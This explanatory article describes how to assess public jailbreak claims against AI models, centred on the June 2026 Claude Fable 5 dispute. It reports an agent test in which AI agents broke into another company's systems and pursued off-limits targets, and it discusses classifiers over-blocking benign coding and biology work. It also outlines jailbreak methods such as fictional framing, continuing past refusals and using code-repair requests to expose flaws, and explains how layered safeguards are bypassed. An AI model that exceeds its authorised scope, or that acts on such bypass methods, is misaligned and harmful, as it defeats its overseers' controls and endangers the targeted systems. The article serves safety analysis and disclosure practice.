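# Public jailbreak claims after AI model launches: how to check them and what they show about safeguards

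## What a jailbreak claim is, and which safeguards it says were bypassed

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do something its safeguards should block. Safeguards here are everything the developer uses to prevent misuse: training the model to refuse, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers, rules about who gets access, and monitoring of accounts. A jailbreak claim is a public statement, with or without evidence, that someone has jailbroken a named model. A typical example is *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*, a press release of 11 February 2026 from AIM Intelligence, a Seoul AI safety firm. The firm announced that its staff had got past the safeguards of Anthropic's newest model half an hour after its release on 6 February.

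Most jailbreak methods are variations on a few ideas. Kumari's *Explained* lists role play that presents a forbidden request as fiction, wording that hides what the user wants, and conversations that start harmlessly and gradually move toward a forbidden request. These methods can work because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and no training set covers every phrasing of a request. A model can also respond differently to the same prompt each time, so a failed attempt may succeed when repeated.

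"The model was jailbroken" leaves open which safeguard failed. A current commercial system has several.

### One request, from the login to the next update

Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to write an exploit (code that uses a flaw in software to break into it).

The first thing to check in a jailbreak claim is what the account was allowed to do. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners who do defensive security work. OpenAI also varies access by account. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's September flagship, completes 2.4% of tasks that ask for a proof-of-concept exploit when used under ordinary settings, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, an access tier for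 vetted defenders. A screenshot of exploit code from Astra is therefore evidence of a jailbreak only if the account that produced it lacked Daybreak Blue access.

The request then goes through safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. According to *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a developer guide from Fable 5's launch day, the classifiers ran on every request and covered offensive cybersecurity, biology and the life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. They also check files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block.

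Defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things, so it is hard to decide which requests to block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The first is prohibited uses, such as building ransomware. The second, "high-risk dual use", covers exploit development and penetration testing, which Anthropic also wants Fable 5 to block until the company can better tell who is asking. The third, "low-risk dual use", includes finding flaws that other tools already find, and the fourth, "benign use", includes debugging and installing patches. The classifiers deliberately block a large fraction of the low-risk requests and some of the benign ones so that fewer harmful requests get through. These blocked but probably harmless requests are the safety margin, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

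A user can get past the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous if the request fell within the margin. Anthropic says the bypass behind the Fable 5 dispute of June 2026 was of this kind, though the company has an obvious interest in that interpretation.

What happens to a blocked request depends on the product. Anthropic's apps use fallback, sending the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Claude Opus 4.8 currently answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biological ones, and the app shows a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Developers who connect through the API, the interface for other software, get a stop signal unless they switch fallback on. In June, even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting, according to *Claude's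 Benchmark Problems*. A person who posts a "Fable 5" answer as a jailbreak may therefore be posting an answer from Opus 4.8, without having bypassed the Fable 5 classifiers.

If the request gets through, the model itself may still decline because of its refusal training. OpenAI tests this layer with the production safeguards switched off. On a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, Astra refused 91.5% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. On high-risk biology, Sol refused only 5.8%, but OpenAI generated those prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models. Members of the public who used Sol also faced the classifiers, so the 5.8% figure is weak evidence of a user's chances against the whole system.

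More checks run while the model writes its answer. OpenAI's "activation classifiers" monitor the model's internal signals. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check reviews the content, then either resumes the answer or stops it for good. A two-tier monitor also scans the conversation. A fast classifier first flags anything on biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics. A model trained to reason about safety policy then places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it ranks as high risk.

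Some safeguards act only after the model has answered. OpenAI can move a suspicious account to stricter settings, suspend it or ban it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 prompts and outputs for 30 days and reviews past usage for patterns of misuse. These measures don't prevent the first harmful answer, but they matter because serious harm usually takes more than one. In OpenAI's threat model for biological weapons, for example, an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps.

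A jailbreak claim needs a date as well as a model name, because developers change safeguards after launch. Anthropic says that the classifier it trained after the June report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding work. Updates can also loosen a safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change in what is blocked that lets through many more benign biology requests than at launch. An answer that would have counted as a bypass in June may now be allowed.

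### Talking a model round, and getting past a classifier

Some jailbreaks work by arguing a chatbot out of a refusal, which is what most people picture when they hear the word. These bypass only the model's refusal training. Getting past a classifier is different, because a classifier is a separate system that keeps running even if the model is persuaded.

In a November 2026 test, the evaluation firm Vals gave commercial models simulated drone footage of a battlefield and asked them to mark military targets. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports that Astra marked at least one target in 6% of its responses under ordinary instructions and in 92% once the researchers called the scene a video game. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 36% to 82%. Vals also reported that no API-level classifier blocked any of its requests. OpenAI says its two-tier monitor screens for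 biological, chemical and cyber content, which doesn't include drone targeting, so there may have been no classifier to bypass. The result is still troubling, but it doesn't show whether the same trick would get anyone help with a pathogen.

In one part of the Vals study, the game story had little to bypass because the safeguard was mostly absent already. When shown satellite images of a school beside a military complex in Minab, Iran, Claude Opus 5.5 picked out the school as a potential target in 22 of 32 trials without the game story and 23 of 32 with it.

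In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal policy for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on plans for a bombing or an attack on the power grid. The tests triggered more of the layers, including refusals, removed information and account suspensions, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The investigators still got usable material from each platform in under 12 hours. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether that was a safety measure or a fault.

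Evaluators have started to distinguish blocks at the API from refusals by the model. Artificial Analysis does this in *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests.

Percentages like those from Vals are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. They depend on the judge (Vals counted any marked target, accurate or not) and on the number of tries. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports a 5.7% chance that a single attempt to jailbreak Google's Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons succeeds. If attempts were independent, which is probably not quite true, the chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts would be 1 − 0.943¹⁵, or about 59%.

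Capability gain, also called uplift, is what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. A success rate does not measure it. Anthropic raised this objection with the GAO, asking whether the tests showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and the GAO conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a November 2026 industry proposal that includes capability gain among its grading criteria.

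Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour or a few requests, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests. Organisations set different tests for "universal", and claimants use the word loosely. AIM Intelligence said its jailbreak of Opus 4.6 had worked on multiple sensitive topics, and called it "near-universal" on that basis.

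### Other events that go by the same name

A leaked system prompt is probably the most harmless kind of claimed jailbreak. A system prompt is the instructions a developer puts before every conversation, and users regularly get models to repeat it. Anthropic does not try to prevent this and publishes its own system prompts.

Prompt injection is more serious and more often confused with jailbreaking. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and a model that reads the text on a user's behalf follows them. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Susceptibility varies widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's rates of compromise within 15 attacks as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

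Sources use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, which presents a scoring system for jailbreaks, opens with "Jailbreaks, also known as prompt injections". Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development* reports that in 2024 the GAO used "prompt injection" for a user who asks for a story about how someone builds a bomb, which is a jailbreak by the definitions above. OpenAI uses "direct" prompt injection for users' own attempts to override a developer's instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking. When a claim uses either term, it is safer to ask who wrote the hostile text and whom it was aimed at.

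Developers of open-weight models publish the model's parameters, so anyone can run a copy on their own machines. That copy runs without the developer's classifiers and account monitoring, and whoever downloads it can train it to stop refusing requests. This doesn't require a jailbreak prompt, and the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. A claim that someone removed an open-weight model's safeguards is therefore about different defences than a claim that someone jailbroke a hosted model.

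Finally, an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can exceed its instructions even when nobody is trying to make it do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model as two separate routes to harm. Its example of unauthorised action is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. In a later simulation built from the hardest tasks of that test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards pursued off-limits targets in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none. This result doesn't measure how Astra would respond to a user trying to misuse it.

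Kumari points out that a successful jailbreak does not by itself mean that anyone has hacked a company or stolen its data; that depends on what the model had access to.

### Who makes the claims, and what follows

Independent hackers gain a reputation from jailbreak claims, and sometimes an influential audience. Techzine's *ChatGPT easily bypasses its own guardrails; all LLMs are inherently unsafe* reports on Kevin Zwaan, whose team says it got past the restrictions on two of OpenAI's smaller or older models through conversation. A professor had already described the team's earlier work on Claude to 100 government security chiefs at a dinner. Techzine's reporter read the whole conversation with ChatGPT, which allows much more checking than a screenshot, but the headline overgeneralizes the result to all language models.

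AIM Intelligence may be right about Opus 4.6, but the security company both found the flaw and judged how serious it was, and it stood to gain business from the publicity.

Academics and research organisations want publications and influence over policy, and they tend to show more of their method. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack over 7,826 harmful requests, and judged every apparent success a second time. It also showcases HackAgent, the attack toolkit used to produce the results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared four leading models under identical conditions, estimating what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably.

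Public bodies have no product to promote, though the politicians who commission their work have agendas. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO audit, called for legislation on the day it came out. The GAO withheld its prompts and did not say which chatbot produced which result, which is prudent but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

Naming a well-known model helps journalists make a story out of a jailbreak claim. The IBTimes UK headline about drones singles out Claude, but the largest increase in the article, from 6% to 92%, was for an OpenAI model.

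The usual sequence is a post or press release, news coverage, a company reply, and then a patch. The replies have become fairly predictable. After the Vals report, Anthropic said that the examples broke its rules, that it would ban users who behaved this way, and that more safeguards were coming. After the GAO report, Google pointed out that the tests had used earlier models, and OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on Astra and reported more refusals. OpenAI's result may well be true, but nobody outside the company has verified it, and OpenAI has as much at stake in its answer as any claimant has in the accusation.

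In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately and publishes after an agreed time, so that the company can fix it first. Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 at the end of June 2026. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to tell them.

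## The Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and took it offline on the evening of Friday 12 June, after the US government ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to the model. In those four days, two unconnected parties claimed to have got past its safeguards. A pseudonymous hacker posted screenshots on X. Researchers at Amazon wrote a report that went to Anthropic and the government, and Amazon does not appear to have published it.

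The government acted on the Amazon report, but some later accounts conflate that report with the hacker's claim. 0DIN (2026), whose products include a jailbreak scanner, called the hacker's "viral jailbreak" the immediate cause of the shutdown, although Anthropic and the administration both attribute the order to a partner company's finding.

### Before the launch

Anthropic and US security officials already distrusted each other when Fable 5 came out. In April, Anthropic had given twelve US companies, including Amazon, an earlier Mythos model so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. It considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a public release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including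 a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. According to The Washington Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

The two sides also disagree about whether the government had agreed to the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told officials the 9 June date several times and that nobody objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). But *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, in The Decoder, reports that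 officials accused Anthropic of ignoring a new presidential order on AI and cybersecurity and releasing the model without explicit approval. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the process under that order as voluntary (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026), so it is unclear what approval Anthropic would have needed.

Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), however, the UK institute built a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours.

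### Pliny the Liberator's screenshots

On 10 June, the pseudonymous hacker Pliny the Liberator, known for jailbreaking new models, announced on X that Fable 5 had been "liberated". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents together to draw out useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The evidence was a handful of screenshots. Pliny also published a long text said to be Fable 5's system prompt, covering the model's personality and tone, when it should refuse, and how fallback works.

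An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that some of Pliny's screenshots did not come from Fable 5. This reply is the first-hand source for that claim, which other outlets have repeated. The spokesperson said the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general, publicly available information. In the company's view, the technique had got the model to continue after it declined, which works on nearly all language models but does not disable the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said a wider review of recent usage had found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards.

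The dispute is partly about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic's spokesperson reserved the word for something that defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with, for example, a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In the everyday sense, Pliny may well have jailbroken the model without getting past a classifier. If so, the post was accurate about the refusal training but misleading about the system as a whole.

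An outsider could check whether the information was public by searching online for what the legible screenshots show, but checking which model wrote each answer is much harder. Fallback is an obvious possible explanation, since Fable 5 passed blocked requests on sensitive subjects to Claude Opus 4.8, but SecurityWeek does not report Anthropic saying so or identifying the screenshots it meant. Outsiders don't have Anthropic's usage records, so they have only its word for this part of its reply, and only Pliny's word that all the answers came from Fable 5.

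According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026), the most serious allegation was that Fable 5 had given guidance on exploiting low-level software flaws. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block exploit development, among other things, so a detailed answer of this kind from Fable 5 itself would be evidence against both the classifiers and the refusal training. Anthropic's general reply implicitly covers this allegation, but as far as the press accounts show, the company has not addressed the example specifically.

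VPNCentral also reported that Anthropic had not confirmed that the published system prompt was genuine. Even a genuine one would not show that a safeguard had failed.

Others had about two days to try to repeat Pliny's result before the model went offline. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a different cybersecurity classifier, so a failed attempt after that date is poor evidence about what the model would have done on 10 June.

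### The Amazon report

Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards while testing the model in the days after its release. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic, which is how coordinated disclosure is supposed to begin. Amazon has never publicly confirmed the tests. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. But Anthropic has named Amazon's researchers as the source and says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon, so there is little doubt about who did the work.

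Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, gives the fullest public description of the report in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic showed her the report privately, and she writes that she seems to be the only outside expert who has read it. The researchers used open-source code with flaws listed in the public vulnerability catalogue, and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to repair the code, and Fable 5 produced patches. It took the researchers several manual steps to turn this output into scripts for testing the patches.

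Moussouris concludes that this was not a bypass, because defenders make such requests every day. She told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). But she also said the researchers had been trying to get round Fable 5's guardrails, and she describes the model refusing a request, then doing much the same work when the request was reworded. That fits the ordinary meaning of a jailbreak. Anthropic itself later called it a bypass, so the real dispute is over how much it mattered.

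Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* why the method could matter. A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker can give the model someone else's code, ask for repairs, and read the patches to find the weak points. Moussouris does not deny that attackers could use the method, but she argues that developers can't remove a model's ability to find flaws without also removing its ability to fix them, and that attackers have plenty of other models to choose from.

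She is reasonably but not fully independent. She serves on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and her view of the controls was predictable because she had spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work. Her description of the tests is more useful than her opinion of the policy.

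The accounts of the report also differ on what code Fable 5 produced, which affects how serious the report is. On 12 June Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, but did not mention exploit code. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. In her blog post, Moussouris describes scripts that test patches, though she told the Washington Examiner that these could be turned into proof-of-concept code in several stages. Only the report could settle whether the model wrote a working demonstration itself or the researchers assembled one from its output. The difference matters because Anthropic counts repairing known flaws as benign but says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. If Fable 5 wrote the exploit itself, at least one result went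 beyond the harmless requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution.

### The order of 12 June

Amazon's finding reached the government on Thursday 11 June. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

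Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. What they said is not public. CNAS, a Washington think tank, writes that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, so the government may have had more evidence than the one report. Anthropic understood that officials had received a single potential jailbreak, and said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of that.

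The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a national security threat, with no further details. In the talks that followed, Anthropic's leaders argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things, but they did not persuade the officials. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

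The order's existence and terms are much better established than the conversations before it. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Reuters saw a copy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before offering either model abroad or to any foreign national, including those in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Lutnick cited the risk in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

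David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, set out the administration's case on X the next day, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The government then issued the order "reluctantly", and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Sacks found it hard to see how a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could be minor, and he pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

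This case deserves more credit than Anthropic's defenders tended to give it. CNAS quotes the administration as calling its source a "highly credible trusted partner", and Amazon fits that description. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had worked with Mythos since April, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5. An official who learned on a Thursday night that the safeguards were flawed had some reason for alarm. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously and moved to fix it or pause access.

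A credible source makes it likely that the bypass worked, but is much weaker evidence of how dangerous it was. Sacks was also relaying his own conclusions from conversations with people inside and outside government. Anthropic spent part of the following two weeks training a new classifier, so the request to fix the flaw in 90 minutes was in practice a request to withdraw the model.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Earlier in the year, the government had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.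 Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", might have made matters worse.

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to do this. Mayer Brown points out that the department had previously said remote use of cloud software is not an export. The firm also says there was no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreign person on these grounds. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that the controls took good tools away from defenders while attackers could use other models. Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon paper, so the letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak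 than it may seem.

### Anthropic's comparison tests

From the first evening, Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. On 12 June it named only OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In its 30 June post, Anthropic said that many less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also tried the single exploit demonstration on a wider range of models, and said that all of them reproduced it, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and five Claude models, from Opus 4.8 down to Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 is much smaller than Fable 5, so this is a strong result if it is accurate.

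No outsider can repeat the tests exactly, because the code Amazon used is not public. Anthropic does not report success rates, the number of attempts, or how much guidance the other models received. The results are still plausible. Moussouris describes the material as known flaws and planted ones, which suggests fairly easy targets. The open letter also says that GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi can review code for flaws in a similar way, and its signatories include people who use such tools at work. Press reports of the comparison, such as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, take the results from Anthropic's post, so they aren't independent confirmation.

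The tests help assess what the Amazon researchers obtained, but they show much less about what someone else could have obtained with the same technique. A flaw that Haiku 4.5 can exploit is too easy a test to show whether the technique would also have unlocked the abilities that set Mythos apart. The government was worried about those abilities, so showing that weaker models can do easy tasks does not answer its concern. An administration official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

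In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed an experiment to test whether the Amazon technique exposes capabilities unique to Mythos. It would use valuable real code with a still unpatched flaw that Mythos found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Without knowing where the flaw is, some testers would attack the code through Fable 5 with the Amazon technique, while others would use the two weaker models. The experiment would compare how far each group got. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but describes no test like this one. As far as is known, the government has not published one either, though it had more reason than anyone to run it.

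### How the models came back

Talks in Washington began that weekend and had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan. Ten days later the government let Mythos 5 return first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it. This order makes sense if safeguards include account controls as well as classifiers. Mythos 5 depends on controlling who has an account, and a jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't help anyone get one. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged and reserved Lutnick's right to alter the list of approved organisations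 at any time.

On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available again worldwide. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, though not in enough detail to help an attacker. The company does not say how many attempts the figure is based on or how much the testers varied their wording. The figure covers only one known technique, and the next jailbreak will probably use a different one.

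The fix also causes more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Users had already complained that the launch version blocked too much. Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, her first prediction was wrong, at least for this technique. Her second seems to have been right, but without the false-alarm rate, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much worse the model became.

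The repair is also strange because requests that the new classifier blocks in Anthropic's apps go to Opus 4.8, which, by Anthropic's account, can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8 declines, a user who tries the Amazon technique today may get the same help. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the original finding was minor. It also suggests that the new classifier did more to satisfy the government than to protect anyone from the specific outputs in the report. The comparison tests did not rule out that the technique could work on harder targets, and the classifier's security value would lie in preventing that.

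Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic quotes no CAISI document and gives none of CAISI's results, and CAISI does not appear to have published an assessment of its own. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the judgement would be striking, because it comes from the department that had issued the order and covers the safeguards that Amazon got past. It would still be compatible with a bypass, since a safeguard can stop nearly every attack and miss one.

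Besides the new classifier, the settlement included conditions that Anthropic agreed to before the government lifted the restrictions, among them proactively looking for and addressing security problems, according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic says it committed to giving the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards before release, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It also set up a team to monitor jailbreak reporting channels around the clock and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

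Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure of Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The formal reason, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, was an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. That wording would fit equally well whether officials had come to see the June finding as minor or still thought it serious but were satisfied with the new classifier and Anthropic's promises.

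## Three readings of a launch-week jailbreak

People interpreted the Fable 5 jailbreak claims of June 2026 in three ways that also come up with claims about other models. Critics of safeguards take a quick public bypass as proof that the safeguards don't work. Developers answer that nobody can make a model resist every attack, and that most public jailbreaks do little harm. Outside testers and policy researchers tend to say that a claim shows little either way until someone independent has tested it.

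### The critics: safeguards that fail within days

The security technologist Schneier (2026) makes the critics' case in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. He writes that Fable 5 was supposedly the safe version of Mythos, with guardrails to ensure that nobody could use it for cyberattacks, and that people got around that restriction within days. On this reading, a safeguard has failed if somebody does what it was meant to prevent, whether or not any harm follows.

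But Anthropic had said at launch that it probably couldn't prevent every jailbreak, so one bypass doesn't contradict what the company claimed. Schneier also doesn't discuss how serious the bypass was. One of his readers, Matthias Urlichs, objected in the comments that Pliny seemed to have needed many tricks and rare experience, and that the vast majority of users couldn't do the same.

AIM Intelligence, the Seoul firm that claimed to have jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 in half an hour, argues that safeguards are falling behind. Its chief technology officer, Ha-on Park, said that "traditional safety approaches aren't scaling with capability advances". The firm says it had recently bypassed the filters of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in under five minutes. AIM also says Anthropic's own documentation shows that Opus 4.6 refused only 14% of questions about AI safety research, down from about 60%. It argues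 that this change, which made the model more useful to researchers, also gave attackers a way in. That explanation is plausible, and it would mean that developers can weaken safeguards by accident. But two fast bypasses don't establish a trend without evidence that earlier models took longer to break, and AIM doesn't make that comparison in its press release.

Other critics think no developer can avoid the problem. Arms Cyber, a security vendor, calls model-level guardrails "structurally insufficient" and says the same limits apply to every leading AI company. An attacker needs to find only one wording of a request that a classifier gets wrong. A summary of the Lenny's Podcast episode *Sander Schulhoff on AI Security and Guardrails* credits Schulhoff, who founded the prompt-hacking competition HackAPrompt, with saying that the number of possible attacks is infinite and that there is an "intelligence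 gap". He presumably means the gap between the main model and the smaller systems that screen its conversations, since a capable model may understand a disguised request that its classifier doesn't.

Security engineers also tend to hold safeguards to a higher standard than AI developers do. In a collection of his posts on jailbreaking, the software developer Willison (2026) says of a 2025 Claude model that let through about one attack in ten, "In application security, 99% is a failing grade." He was writing about prompt injection, but the same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, because an attacker can keep trying and then share whatever works.

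Pliny the Liberator goes further and rejects guardrails altogether. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* interviews Pliny and a fellow hacker, John V. The hosts summarise the pair's view of guardrails as "security theater that punishes capability while doing nothing for real safety". The two hackers think locking down the leading models is futile when open-source ones are close behind, and that real safety work happens in the physical world. If they are right, a public jailbreak helps people by showing them that the guardrails never protected them.

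The critics also complain that the safeguards restrict honest users, while anyone who finds a working jailbreak can avoid them. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic admitted that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. The company also said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The fallback rate probably varied widely between users, since a biologist would have met the restrictions constantly and a novelist hardly ever. Willison and Katie Moussouris, neither of whom thinks the Amazon technique was dangerous, make the same complaint about restrictions on cybersecurity work. Willison thinks treating a request to fix code as an attack is absurd, because security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

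Critics who agree that safeguards fail can want opposite remedies. Pliny would like fewer guardrails, while AIM Intelligence sells them.

### The developers: jailbreaks should be slow, costly and easy to detect

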